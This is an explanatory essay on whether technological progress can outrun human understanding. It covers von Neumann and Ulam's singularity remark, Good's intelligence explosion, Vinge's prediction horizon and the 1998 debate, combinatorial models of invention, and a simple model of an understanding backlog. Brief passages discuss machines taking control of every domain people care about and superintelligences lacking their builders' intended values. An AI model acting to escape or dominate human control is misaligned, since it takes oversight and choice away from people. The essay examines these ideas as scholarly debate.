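# Can technological progress outrun human understanding, and what would be a point of no return?

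## What it means for progress to outrun understanding

The idea that technology might advance faster than people can understand it goes back at least to the 1940s. Its best-known early statement is a remark by John von Neumann (1903–1957), the Hungarian-born mathematician who pioneered game theory and the modern computer. In *John von Neumann*, a memorial article, his friend Stanislaw Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology and the changes in how people live. Ulam wrote that this "gives the appearance of approaching some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which "human affairs, as we know them, could not continue". In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops behaving as it does elsewhere, as 1/x does at zero.

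The remark includes a claim that technology is accelerating and suggests that this leads to some kind of break. Ulam gives no date or cause, and he doesn't say whether human life, present institutions, or only the habit of expecting next year to resemble this one would end. He doesn't mention understanding. The exact wording is also not very reliable, because the sentence paraphrases an undated conversation, and when Ulam (1957) sent a first draft of the article to the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, he warned that he had written it in haste and had not yet corrected it.

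Three years earlier, von Neumann's own essay, *Can we survive technology?* (1955), described a crisis of geography and politics. He observed that faster machines had done little to shorten large undertakings, because human reaction times and habits fix most time scales. Instead, the extra speed had let political and economic units operate over wider areas in the same time. By 1955 this expansion was running up against the limits of the planet, and a minor invention in nuclear weaponry could decide a war before anyone had time to devise a countermeasure. Comprehension plays almost no part in the essay. The later debate about understanding also describes technology speeding up against a fixed human limit, but that limit is the speed at which people can learn rather than their reaction time.

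### Discovery, invention and what it takes to understand a result

In *Knowledge, Technology, and Economic Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, the economic historian Joel Mokyr (1999) distinguishes what a society knows about nature from its techniques, which are its instructions for getting things done. A discovery adds to the knowledge of nature, and an invention adds to the techniques. The European Patent Office's *Guidelines for Examination* make the same distinction in patent law. Finding that a known material withstands mechanical shock is a discovery, which nobody can patent, but a railway sleeper made of that material may well be a patentable invention.

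People have often invented things before understanding why they worked. According to the Nobel Prize's *From stagnation to sustained growth* (2025), a background paper on the economics prize that Mokyr shared, innovators before the Industrial Revolution mostly knew that something worked but not why, which made it hard to build on. In the nineteenth century, the Hungarian physician Ignaz Semmelweis saw that far fewer mothers died when hospital staff washed their hands, but he could not identify the bacteria that caused the deaths. The paper suggests that this delayed the acceptance of his ideas.

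What Semmelweis had was a result that he could check and could not explain. Heidari and Mohseni (2026), in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, give this condition a name. A *verified finding* is a claim whose correctness someone has checked by methods the research community accepts, such as replication or formal proof-checking. It becomes an *understood finding* once members of the community can also explain it, defend it and contest it. Hoda Heidari, who works on machine learning, and Aydin Mohseni, a philosopher, divide understanding into three dimensions:

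- **Comprehension**: people can explain the claims, assumptions, methods and limitations.
- **Critical assessment**: people can challenge and evaluate the claims, and reject them if necessary.
- **Capability retention**: the community can go on exercising the skills involved without depending wholly on a particular AI system.

In October 2026 the AI company OpenAI released a large set of new results in mathematics and theoretical computer science, many of them in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. The check establishes that a proof is correct, but a mathematician may follow the proof line by line without learning why the theorem holds. To comprehend the result, mathematicians would have to pick out the key ideas. Understanding it fully would also require them to be able to criticize those ideas, and to reproduce the argument without the machine and apply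 its methods to new problems. Heidari and Mohseni expect comprehension to remain feasible in many cases, but they think heavy reliance on AI erodes the other two dimensions of understanding more easily.

This definition is demanding, and capability retention is its most debatable part. A community might be able to explain and contest a result today but train nobody to do so in twenty years. One could say that such a community does understand the result, and that whether its understanding will last is a separate question. The choice of definition affects measurement, because a test of comprehension alone will pass more results than a test of all three parts. Heidari and Mohseni also grant that understanding comes in degrees, so any line between understood and not understood is partly a convention.

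A *backlog of understanding* consists of verified findings that no human yet understands. These findings can still be useful. Doctors used general anesthesia for more than a century without a complete account of its mechanism, and they still use lithium that way. Heidari and Mohseni would let people act on such findings as long as papers label them as unexplained.

### Rate, ceiling and prediction

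People who fear that progress will outrun understanding may mean any of three things, and evidence for one often isn't evidence for the others.

The *rate* claim is that results arrive faster than people can absorb them. Vannevar Bush, an engineer who had directed American wartime research, made this claim in *As We May Think* (1945), before Ulam's article appeared. He described an investigator "staggered by the findings and conclusions of thousands of other workers", which he "cannot find time to grasp". This investigator lacks only time, and would catch up if he had more hours, more colleagues or a better way of searching the literature.

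The *ceiling* claim is that there are results people could never grasp, however much time and help they had. *The Industrialization of Research* (2026) gives a current version, in which AI systems supply theories that predict experiments with extraordinary accuracy but that "no human mind can truly comprehend". It compares these theories to the moves of chess engines, which players trust because the engines win. The same passage raises the concern that people might need AI to explain the theories as well as to generate them. But if the explanations worked, people would understand the theories with AI as their teacher, and there would be no ceiling.

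Human understanding has a real ceiling only if some theories would stay beyond us however long we worked on them. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) imagined a dog's mind running at very high speed and doubted that a thousand years of "doggy living" would add up to any human insight. It is hard to tell whether any possible theory is as far beyond humans as human insight is beyond that dog. A large backlog of unexplained results doesn't settle the question, because a result may be beyond us or may just not have been explained yet, and the two cases look alike.

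The *prediction* claim is that beyond some date, the prediction horizon, people can no longer usefully forecast events. The philosopher Karl Popper argued for a very general version, which an article on Mises Wire summarizes. He argued that the growth of knowledge influences the course of history, and that nobody can predict this growth by rational methods, because anyone who could predict a future piece of knowledge would already have it. He concluded that nobody can predict the course of history. This argument doesn't depend on how fast technology changes, so if it is sound, it was just as sound in centuries when technology hardly changed.

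Acceleration might make forecasting easier. In an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that the strongest believers in accelerating change think technology follows smooth curves, which would let people date future inventions with fair precision. In the strongest version of Vinge's view, the future after smarter minds arrive is absolutely unpredictable. These claims contradict each other, and Yudkowsky complained that people kept mixing them into one "Singularity paste". In more ordinary cases, too, people can predict an effect without fully understanding it. A doctor who prescribes lithium has a fair idea of what it will do for the patient but can't fully explain why.

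It is unclear which of the three von Neumann had in mind. Vinge took him to mean "normal progress" rather than superhuman minds, which Vinge considered essential. Without such minds, Vinge expected only "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed", which is a claim about rate. One page later, Ulam's article offers slight evidence that the remark was about forecasting. Ulam wrote that von Neumann's vast knowledge of history shaped his forecasts by "a sort of analytic continuation", the mathematician's term for extending a function beyond the region where it is already known. A singularity is a point that this kind of extension cannot reach. Ulam adds that most of von Neumann's guesses about the Second World War came true, but that his later fear of another calamity almost immediately afterward did not.

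### Whose understanding

Mokyr remarks that people today live better than medieval peasants because "as an aggregate we know more", and then asks who "we" is. In answering, he considers the size of a society's knowledge, how many people hold it, and how hard it is for others to acquire. An advanced student of quantum mechanics can easily access Schrödinger's equation, but the average member of society would find it very difficult. Mokyr argues that when knowledge becomes hard enough to access, it has in effect disappeared.

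If the test is what one person can understand, progress outran understanding long ago. Ulam reports that von Neumann, in one of his last articles, regretted that no single brain could have more than a passing knowledge of more than a third of pure mathematics. Mathematics went on because other people understood the rest. Heidari and Mohseni accordingly attribute understanding to the expert community. No member has to understand everything, but the understanding has to be spread among human members. For the same reason, they distinguish trust in a colleague, who has the understanding and whom others can question, from trust in an opaque machine.

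The people who make decisions are another group. Von Neumann joined the United States Atomic Energy Commission in the mid-1950s, and its chairman, Lewis Strauss, recalled how he would take the most difficult problem apart until "everything looked brilliantly simple" and the others wondered why they had not seen the answer themselves. By Strauss's account, the commissioners understood the problems because one member could explain them. A field may therefore have no backlog while a government, or the voting public, has an enormous one. Most arguments about whether progress can outrun understanding concern the expert community, which is reasonable because the other groups mostly learn from it.

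### A simple model of the backlog

Suppose a field initially produces 100 verified findings a year and that this number doubles every two years, reaching 3,200 in year ten. Suppose also that its members can initially absorb 100 findings a year, so they understand everything at first. What happens next depends on whether their capacity grows.

| Year | New findings | Share understood if capacity stays at 100 | Capacity if it doubles every four years | Share understood with that capacity |
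|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100% | 100 | 100% |
| 2 | 200 | 50% | 141 | 71% |
| 4 | 400 | 25% | 200 | 50% |
| 6 | 800 | 13% | 283 | 35% |
| 8 | 1,600 | 6% | 400 | 25% |
| 10 | 3,200 | 3% | 566 | 18% |

If findings double every *R* years and people's capacity to understand them doubles every *C* years, the share understood after *t* years is 2^(*t*/*C* − *t*/*R*). People keep up indefinitely if *C* equals *R*, but if *C* is longer, the share shrinks towards zero, however small the difference. Heidari and Mohseni also state, without numbers, that the share of verified findings that people understand will fall if output grows faster than the capacity to absorb it.

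The community with growing capacity understands more than five times as many new findings in year ten as it did at the start, but it is still falling behind. A one-time improvement does not help for long. If better teaching doubled the fixed capacity overnight, from 100 to 200, the share understood in year ten would be 6% instead of 3%, the same as in year eight without the improvement.

Unexplained findings accumulate into a backlog, which is measured separately from the yearly share. From year zero through year ten, the backlog reaches about 9,600 findings in the community with fixed capacity and about 7,700 in the one with growing capacity. If new findings then stopped, the first community would need 96 years to clear its backlog, and the second would need about 14, even if its capacity grew no further.

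*The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* (2026) makes such an extrapolation from measurements by METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, of the length of tasks that AI agents can complete half the time. That length had been doubling every seven months, and every four months in 2024–2025. If the trend continues while human capacity to verify results stays constant, the gap between the two grows by a factor of roughly 250 to 30,000 within five years. This extrapolation is open to doubt because task length does not measure how many findings an agent produces, and because capacity to verify is not constant where machines do the checking, as the Lean proofs of October 2026 show. The capacity to understand may be much closer to constant, but METR's figures do not measure it.

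A further and perhaps worse problem is that the table treats every finding as the same amount of work. *Managing Verification Debt* (2026) notes that a brief answer from an AI system may contain an assumption that takes days to investigate, while a long synthesis of familiar material may be easy to assess. Suppose the 3,200 findings of year ten are all consequences of 100 new ideas, 32 to each idea, and anyone who grasps an idea can see what follows from it. Then the community that seemed to understand 3% of its field understands all of it. But if one of those ideas takes a whole career to master, the table greatly overstates how much the community understands.

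The main views about outrunning differ over these quantities. Those who expect greater minds to take over research think the doubling time for findings will keep getting shorter, while those who expect progress to slow think it will lengthen before the share gets very small. If breakthroughs only recombine known parts, people who know the parts already have a start on each new result and need less effort to understand it than is assumed in the table. Those who think discovery sets the pace would leave most inventions out of the count. The dispute about a ceiling is over whether human capacity is zero for some findings, because no growth rate would help with those.

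## The view that greater minds will carry progress beyond us

Until very recently, every discovery and invention came from a mind much like the minds that then had to learn about it. Many of those who think progress will outrun people for good expect machines to end this arrangement. The classic argument is by I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, reasoned roughly as follows:

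1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever".
2. Designing machines is one of these activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
4. There would then be an "intelligence explosion", and "the intelligence of man would be left far behind".
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is thus the last invention people need ever make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

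Good doesn't explain why the new machines would be better than the ultraintelligent machine that designs them. Presumably it is because people designed that machine, so a better designer ought to be able to improve on it. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century, but no one did.

Whether the improvements add up to an explosion depends on how much each one helps produce the next, which the argument doesn't specify. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, discusses a common equation for the growth of knowledge, d*X*/d*t* = *gX*^φ, where *g* sets the basic rate and φ measures how strongly existing knowledge helps people find more. The same equation can describe Good's machines if *X* is the ability of the best one. Suppose its first doubling takes two years. If φ is 1, every later doubling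 also takes two years, so growth is exponential. If φ is 2, the doublings take two years, one year, six months and so on, and *X* becomes infinite after four years. If φ is ½, the doublings take two years, 2.8 years, four years and so on, each longer than the last. Good wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but critics who expect diminishing returns would put φ below 1.

A low φ would not prevent people from being overtaken, because *X* keeps growing in all three cases. Anders Sandberg, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, also describes a "linear takeover" without acceleration. Human intelligence stays at a constant level *H*, machine intelligence is *a* + *bt*, and the machines pull ahead at time (*H* − *a*)/*b*. People notice differences near their own level much more than differences far below it, so steady improvement might look like a sudden jump.

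In his abstract, Good expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain vast artificial neural circuitry, and he thought a theory of how groups of brain cells work together would partly explain its behavior. Later machines would all be designed by other machines, "and who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" Good leaves open whether people could learn those principles, since people often fail to guess a principle but learn it without much trouble once somebody has found it.

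### Vinge's wall across the future

Vernor Vinge first wrote that progress would outrun human understanding in January 1983, in a short piece for the magazine *Omni*. In *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, he calls the piece his "first in-print fling at the Singularity". In the extract in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry, he predicted that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own. He compared the transition that would follow to the center of a black hole, which nobody can see into, and wrote that the world would "pass far beyond our understanding".

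Vinge had a professional reason to worry about this. Science-fiction writers like him try to work out in detail what technology will do, and he thought that smarter minds made it impossible to write a realistic story about an interstellar future. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the 1993 essay in which he imagined the speeded-up dog, he described writers running into "an opaque wall across the future". They had once been able to place the unknowable millions of years away, but their most careful extrapolations now put it in the near future.

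The essay lists four ways superhuman intelligence might arrive: computers, large networks that "wake up" together with their users, very close links between people and machines, and biological improvement of the brain. Vinge said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030, a period that has not yet ended. He thought Good had understood the runaway but had not pursued its most disturbing consequences. Vinge argued that an ultraintelligent machine would not be humanity's tool, any more than humans are the tools of rabbits or chimpanzees.

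Part of the essay's argument is about speed. Natural selection solves problems slowly, by trying things out in the real world. Humans can run "what if" experiments in their heads, so they can solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines that ran such simulations much faster still would create a similar gap between them and us. The analogy holds only if the speed of simulation is what limits progress.

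Vinge did not think speed was the main thing, however. He called a mind like ours that merely runs faster "weak superhumanity", and one that differs in more than clock speed "strong superhumanity". He drew this distinction because of the dog example. He admitted that strong superhumanity is hard to describe, but suggested that such minds would probably communicate at widely varying bandwidths, some far higher than speech or writing. They might copy and merge pieces of themselves, and a single self might grow or shrink to suit the problem. He thought human ideas of good and evil would not fit such beings, because those ideas assume separate, unchanging minds joined by slow links.

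The best-known version of the point is a comparison Vinge made in 1997, which More reproduces in *Remembering Vernor Vinge*. If you brought Mark Twain forward to 1997, you could explain the modern world to him in a day or two, and Vinge thought he would love it. A goldfish given the same explanation would remain "permanently clueless". In the terms used earlier, Twain has a problem of rate, because he can catch up on the century of news he missed. Slowing the news down wouldn't help the goldfish, which has a ceiling because it lacks the capacity to take in any of it.

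Vinge even doubted that progress could outrun people by speed alone. In a 2008 interview published in Orban's *Remembering Vernor Vinge* (not More's tribute of the same title), he said that without superhuman minds, von Neumann's vision of progress too fast for people to understand probably wouldn't come about. His 1998 reply to critics suggests why. In it, he argued that if people had advanced nanotechnology but no superintelligence, their tools and design problems would become so complex that progress would level off. If people's ability to manage their technology limits progress in this way, the fixed-capacity community in the earlier table could not keep producing 3,200 findings a year for long unless something other than its members was doing the research.

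### The 1998 debate

By the mid-1990s Vinge was making the claim in its most extreme form. In *Singular Visionary*, a *Wired* interview with Kelly (1995), he said he used the word "singularity" because "things are completely unknowable beyond that point". The economist Robin Hanson thought people talked about this idea constantly but hardly ever examined it. In 1998 he invited 34 people to comment, as he recounts in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*. Thirteen did, Vinge answered them, and two weeks of open argument followed on the Extropians email list, a forum for technological optimists.

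In his answers, Vinge reduced his position to the claims that superhuman intelligence "appears to be a plausible eventuality" if technical progress continues for another few years, and that it would yield forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past".

This claim is much weaker than "completely unknowable". It compares future progress with past progress, and it could be true even if people continued to understand quite a lot. Vinge called it the "mild form" of his claim and thought it still very credible. He said he had borrowed the word "singularity" from general relativity, where it means a place at which a simple, smooth model fails and "some more complicated description is necessary", and he did not mean that anything would become infinite. On that account, a better model might still work where the simple one fails.

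Vinge had not given up the stronger claim, though. Hanson had argued in his comment that a mind capable of abstract thought could grasp the general nature of much greater minds. Vinge conceded that he had no "killer argument" against this, but said that his intuition still favored unknowability. In a later interview, he told Blaschke that the world after the singularity is "intrinsically unknowable to people on our side". The two-point version is the fairer one to criticize, because Vinge was prepared to defend it in an argument and the evidence for anything stronger is a comparison with goldfish.

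In his reply to Hanson, Vinge also said he increasingly found a more "level-headed" picture plausible, in which the self-aware part of a superhuman mind is no bigger than a human one. Most of what goes on in a human head is already unconscious. The superhuman might resemble a person with extraordinarily good intuition, whose conscious part makes decisions based on a vast amount of unconscious work. People could probably talk to such a creature quite easily. But people with good intuition often can't say where an idea came from, and the creature might likewise produce correct results that it couldn't consciously explain. Those results would add to the backlog of things still to be understood, even if no mind were as strange to us as we are to a fish.

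### Predicting what nobody understands

Several commentators thought Vinge had combined claims that could be true without one another. The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three of them. Verticality is the claim that technological progress will become extremely fast, superintelligence is the claim that minds far beyond ours will exist, and unpredictability is the claim that people cannot know what comes afterwards. Vinge seemed to believe all three, but Bostrom was not at all sure that the third would be true even if the other two were.

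Bostrom pointed out that unpredictability is a strong claim, because it means that knowledge of the later world is impossible to get, not just that nobody has it yet. Anyone who believed this would have no reason to try to make the transition go well, since no present action would have foreseeable results. Bostrom himself predicted that a superintelligence would probably spread through space in an expanding sphere, at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. If several independent agents were competing, some of their behavior should be predictable through economic reasoning. And since people will create the first superintelligence, it may well share their values, which would limit where the world could end up.

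These predictions vary in quality. The one about values holds only if the builders succeed in giving a machine the values they intend, and Bostrom allowed that a serious mistake could prevent this. The expanding sphere is a guess about what nearly any powerful agent would want, but Vinge had suggested that we see no other civilizations because they have become too weird to interact with. Still, Bostrom needs only one good prediction to refute "completely unknowable". He granted that people might never grasp what it is like to be a posthuman, but denied that this would stop them from predicting much of what posthumans do. That distinction seems right, since an amateur playing a strong chess engine can easily predict that it will win without being able to predict its moves.

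Hal Finney, a programmer who took part in the discussion on the email list, made a similar point about animals. Insects understand human society poorly, but a butterfly's behavior embodies a crude model of the world in which large animals should be avoided, and that model works reasonably well on humans. Lice and cockroaches have thrived by living with us. So a simple mind may correctly predict a greater one in the few respects that matter to it. This is only partly reassuring, because the butterfly's model doesn't cover dangers such as pesticides.

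The physicist Michael Nielsen divided the matter differently. He thought that Vinge's singularity needed three hypotheses:

- **Dominant AI**: machines take control of every area in which people care about being dominant.
- **Incomprehensibility**: if that happens, people can make no predictions about what follows.
- **Defeatism**: technology will make possible whatever the laws of physics allow, so there is no point in trying to predict anything.

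Nielsen found the first point highly questionable. Very intelligent beings may not want to run everything, and may not compete with us for the same things. Humans and bacteria could each be called the dominant species on Earth, depending on what dominance means. Vinge liked this example and agreed that bacteria "really are undominated".

Nielsen argued against incomprehensibility that a prediction only has to make some futures more probable than others. Before the American presidential election of 1996, for example, Bill Clinton was the clear favorite over Bob Dole. One can start by ruling things out. Special relativity implies that anyone who could send a signal faster than light could also send one into the past, which is a strong reason to think that no machine will ever do it. In 1982 physicists noticed that quantum mechanics forbids any device that copies an unknown quantum state. They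 used only facts about the theory that had been available since the 1920s, so this limit on all future technology could have been found half a century earlier. Computer science has similar limits, since no conventional algorithm can solve certain well-defined problems efficiently, however clever its author.

Limits like these hold for a mind of any size, so they are about the best evidence available against the view that people can know nothing about a future with greater minds. If an AI proved that some task was impossible, and a proof checker confirmed it, people would know that no future AI could do that task, even if nobody could follow the proof.

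But the limits exclude very little that people care about. Knowing that a machine can't signal faster than light doesn't tell us what it will decide to do. Nielsen admitted that his examples were arguably not the interesting ones, and he was unsure whether anyone could say much about future politics or economies, which are already hard to forecast. Vinge had once suggested that superhuman minds could attain any goal that a human could state and objectively measure. He accepted that Nielsen had found clear counterexamples, but added that extreme successes remained possible.

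Sandberg's contribution was to sort out what people meant by the word. In a scheme that the writer Damien Broderick reported in the debate, he distinguished three meanings:

- **The transcension**: people turn into, or give way to, something completely different.
- **The inflection point**: the S-shaped curve of progress stops getting steeper and begins to level off.
- **The prediction horizon**: events become too strange to foresee or understand.

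Change is fastest at the inflection point and slows down afterwards, which is nearly the opposite of what most people have in mind. Sandberg considered the transcension the most dangerous idea of the three because it encouraged people to stop thinking and say that nobody can predict anything about the world after the singularity, much as a believer might appeal to the will of God. Vinge replied that the prediction horizon was part of what he had meant. By 2009 Sandberg had found nine meanings of "singularity" in the literature. He listed Good under the intelligence explosion and Vinge under the prediction horizon, and noted that even Vinge's 1993 essay used several of the meanings.

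Hanson shared the worry about people who stopped thinking, and asked Vinge to rebuke fans who told others not to speculate. Vinge answered that he enjoyed such speculation, and that it would be "a matter of life and death" if the transition were slow. His answer is hard to reconcile with the idea that nothing can be known about the future.

### A surge instead of a break

Max More, a philosopher and one of the founders of the Extropian movement, accepted that machines would reach human-level intelligence but saw no reason why they should then quickly surpass it. He pointed out that cognitive scientists, who already have human-level intelligence, have not managed to raise it. Even a very fast thinker would have to run experiments and wait for the results. To change the world, it would also need money and the cooperation of slower people and organizations. Businesses had used computers for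 decades before productivity visibly improved, because they first had to reorganize their work around the computers. He therefore expected a surge in progress, perhaps spread over decades, with no sudden break.

The argument about reorganization is persuasive for factories and hospitals but weaker for mathematics, where a machine can produce and check a proof without waiting for an experiment or an institution, as the Lean proofs of October 2026 show. More's case is also mainly about speed. If he was right and the change takes fifty years, people would have far more time to study what the machines were doing. That would be all the help we needed if we were in Mark Twain's position, but it would not help if we were in the goldfish's.

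In his next message to the list, Hanson wrote that it was hard to object much to "qualitatively less understandable", and named timing as the central issue. Most thoughtful people, he said, would agree that our descendants might become very hard to imagine if they had another billion years to improve their technology. But Vinge was suggesting that this could happen within a few years of the first superhuman machines, with little support, in Hanson's view, except the analogy with natural selection and human thought. Hanson read the analogy as a claim that progress speeds up when the processors involved do. He objected that progress had sped up enormously over the previous hundred thousand years while human brains ran no faster, and that computers had become vastly faster in the twentieth century without much effect on economic growth.

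Vinge did not produce the analysis that Hanson wanted. He still thought a very fast transition likely, but wrote that a slow one "would be ever so much safer, and I hope for one". In mid-September he ranked the possibilities for the email list and put a very fast takeoff first. He put no singularity at all second, because people might never learn to manage the complexity of large software systems. Hanson then gave up, complaining that Vinge's concept seemed to amount to big changes once there are superhumans.

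Vinge did, however, say what evidence would change his mind. In his reply to More, he described a future in which software's effectiveness grows only with the logarithm of hardware power, so each tenfold increase in computing power adds the same small amount. He would bet on that future if engineers kept designing large systems deterministically, piece by piece, but would expect the singularity if they turned to "non-deterministic, biological approaches". Today's leading AI systems are neural networks, which developers train on data instead of writing out their behavior line by line, so this test currently favors Vinge's view. That is evidence for his first point, that superhuman intelligence is plausible, but it has little bearing on his second, because a mind produced by training might still be able to explain itself to us.

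## The view that breakthroughs are new combinations of known parts

Good declined to guess what principles machines would devise, and Vinge suspected that people might never grasp them. Both assumed that greater minds would come up with something really new. A long tradition in economics holds that inventors only combine parts and ideas that already exist, and that a machine would have to do the same. The Austrian economist Joseph Schumpeter described innovation as "new combinations" early in the twentieth century. W. Brian Arthur, an economist at the Santa Fe Institute in New Mexico, has since worked out in detail what inventors combine and how.

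In *The structure of invention*, Arthur (2007) defines a technology as a means to fulfill a human purpose, so methods and processes count as well as devices. Each technology has a central idea, called its base principle, and has components that carry out or support this principle. Each component has its own purpose, so it is also a technology with its own components, and this nesting can go five or six layers deep. An invention is a technology that achieves its purpose through a principle not used for that purpose before.

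### Inside the laser printer

In the early 1970s computers printed on line printers, which had a fixed set of characters and could not produce images. Gary Starkweather, an engineer at Xerox's research center in Palo Alto, wanted to print anything a computer could draw. *Does Technology Evolve?* (Arthur, 2009) lists the parts Starkweather already had: a computer, a laser and xerography (the process used in photocopiers). A copier charges a drum with static electricity and shines an image onto it. The light removes the charge wherever it falls, and toner sticks to the areas still charged. Starkweather's idea was to have the computer control a laser that "painted" the page onto the drum.

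Other people had already thought of this, and most of the work was solving the problems that came with it. To print a page in a few seconds, the laser had to switch on and off 50 million times a second, so Starkweather built a very fast shutter from a polarizing filter and a piezoelectric cell, which responds to voltage. The laser was also too heavy to sweep back and forth across the drum thousands of times a second, so he kept it still and bounced the beam off a spinning mirror with many facets. But the facets had to line up to within six arc-seconds, or one six-hundredth of a degree, and machining them that precisely would have cost too much. Starkweather, whose specialty was optics, added a cylindrical lens that corrected for slightly crooked facets.

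Arthur calls this process recursive. The inventor breaks each problem into smaller ones until existing parts can solve them all. "To invent something", he concludes, "is to find it in what previously exists." The finished invention can then become a part of later ones. He says technology also gains new parts by capturing newly discovered natural phenomena, since no arrangement of flints would make a magnetic resonance scanner.

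This account has some statistical support. In *The mathematical structure of innovation*, Fink and Teimouri (2019) derived a formula for how much reusing combinations as components changes the chance of making new technologies. They tested its predictions on historical data from three domains and concluded that people build technologies out of existing ones rather than from scratch. Yet *Can Recombination Displace Dominant Scientific Ideas* (2025) describes the empirical support for the recombination view as limited and often inconclusive. Both may be right. It is hard to see how anyone could build a device except from things that exist or that people can make, but this doesn't explain why a few combinations become breakthroughs and most do not.

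### Counting the combinations

A hundred components can form 4,950 pairs (100 × 99 / 2) and 161,700 triples (100 × 99 × 98 / 6). A new component adds 100 pairs and 4,950 triples, because it can join each of the old components and each of the old pairs. If combinations can be of any size, *N* components can form 2^*N* of them (counting single components and the empty set), so each new component doubles the total.

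Nearly all of these combinations are useless. *Taking a stab at some psychohistory*, a 2021 article by Matt Clancy, who writes about research on innovation, gives "chicken ice cream" as an example. Clancy supposes that 1% of pairs work, that researchers test every pair, and that each success becomes a component in the next round. Rounding down, this gives the following figures:

| Round | Ideas available | Untested pairs | New ideas |
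|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 4,950 | 49 |
| 1 | 149 | 6,076 | 60 |
| 2 | 209 | 10,710 | 107 |
| 3 | 316 | 28,034 | 280 |
| 4 | 596 | 127,540 | 1,275 |
| 5 | 1,871 | 1,572,075 | 15,720 |
| 6 | 17,591 | 152,963,460 | 1,529,634 |

Growth looks unremarkable for several rounds and then becomes explosive, although the success rate never changes. *Dynamics of a birth-death process based on combinatorial innovation* (2019) uses a more general equation, which comes from Roger Koppl and his co-authors:

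*M*(*t* + 1) = *M*(*t*) + Σ α*ᵢ* × C(*M*(*t*), *i*)

Here *M* is the number of goods that exist, C(*M*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* of them, and α*ᵢ* is the share of those choices that yields something new. Koppl and his co-authors assume this share is smaller for larger combinations, but growth still goes from slow to very fast. They argue that an industrial revolution was therefore bound to happen somewhere eventually, even if people only tinkered at random.

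### Weitzman's limit on processing

If combinations multiply like this, why has income per person in rich countries grown at a fairly steady rate for a century? The economist Martin Weitzman offered an explanation in *Recombinant Growth* (1998). He modeled research on an agricultural station that crosses existing plants to get new varieties. Two old ideas can produce a new one, but only if someone works to develop it, as Thomas Edison did when he tried thousands of materials for the filament of a light bulb. Weitzman concluded that our ability to "process an abundance of potentially new ideas into usable form" ultimately limits growth more than the supply of new ideas does.

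Clancy illustrates this by supposing that each test costs $1 million. The United States had an output of $21 trillion in 2020, so it could pay for 21 million tests a year if it spent money on nothing else. In round five of the table, it could test every pair with less than a tenth of its output. In round six, its entire output would cover only 14% of the pairs, which would yield 210,000 new ideas. The next round would begin with about 26 billion untested pairs, and the same budget would cover less than 0.1% of them.

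From then on, further combinations don't affect the pace, which depends on how fast the resources for research grow. If the economy reinvests part of its income and the success rate stays constant, growth is steady and exponential. Weitzman also found that growth can stop if ideas become harder to combine, and can become infinite if they become easier to combine.

Processing an idea is different from understanding it. Edison could find a filament that worked without knowing why the others failed, so a field may process more than it understands. But an untried combination is not a verified finding, so it doesn't add to the backlog of findings that people have yet to understand. As long as people do the testing, their speed also limits how many results there are to understand. In Weitzman's model, then, the explosion of possible combinations can't outrun human understanding by itself. Something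 would also have to greatly reduce the resources needed to process ideas without doing the same for understanding them.

### Predicting which combinations are worth trying

AI might do this. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2018), in *Finding Needles in Haystacks*, modeled what happens when software predicts which combinations are valuable. They start with a stock of *A* ideas, of which each researcher can reach *A*^φ, where φ is between 0 and 1. If φ is ½, a researcher can reach 10 ideas out of 100 but only 20 out of 400, so the share within anyone's reach falls as knowledge grows. Those 10 ideas allow 2^10 = 1,024 combinations, and 20 ideas allow more than a million. The rate of discovery is

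d*A*/d*t* = β*L*^λ × [(2^(*A*^φ))^θ − 1] / θ

*L* is the number of researchers, λ accounts for some of them duplicating each other's work, and β is a general measure of productivity. The important quantity is θ, which ranges from 0 to 1 and reflects how well researchers can turn a growing number of combinations into discoveries. Suppose φ is ½ and β*L*^λ is 1. If θ is ½, an increase in the stock from 100 ideas to 400 raises the rate of discovery 33-fold, from 62 to 2,046. As θ approaches zero, the same increase only doubles the rate, from about 7 to about 14.

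In that limiting case the equation becomes d*A*/d*t* = β ln(2) *L*^λ*A*^φ, a form that growth economists already used. Growth then settles at λ*n*/(1 − φ), where *n* is the population growth rate. With λ at 1, φ at ½ and a population growing by 1% a year, knowledge grows by 2% a year. Better search engines would permanently raise the growth rate by raising φ, because they put more ideas within each researcher's reach. AI that predicts good combinations would raise θ, but according to Agrawal and colleagues this produces only a burst of discovery, after which growth returns to its earlier rate.

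The burst ends because they assume that θ falls to zero as knowledge grows, on the grounds that complexity will "eventually overwhelm any discovery technology". If θ stayed even slightly above zero, the growth rate would in the end rise without limit. They say the assumption appeals to them partly because unlimited acceleration would break "any reasonable growth model". That is a good reason for an economist to make the assumption, but it isn't evidence that it is true.

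Clancy defends it by pointing out that 266 ideas have about as many combinations as there are atoms in the observable universe, so no computer could search them all. But a search can succeed without being exhaustive. Arthur (2016), in *Technology and Combinatorial Evolution*, describes an experiment he ran with computer scientist Wolfgang Polak. Their program started with a single component, the NAND gate, which outputs 0 only when both its inputs are 1. It combined components at random and kept any circuit that could do one of a list of useful tasks as a new component. Within 250,000 steps, the program had built a circuit that adds two eight-bit numbers, one of 10^177,554 possible circuits of its size.

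It could do this because simpler circuits were useful too. A one-bit adder appeared after 32,000 steps, and adders for two, three and four bits soon followed. The size of a search space is therefore a poor guide to how hard it is to find something there, provided there are useful intermediate results. Whether θ must fall to zero probably depends on the field.

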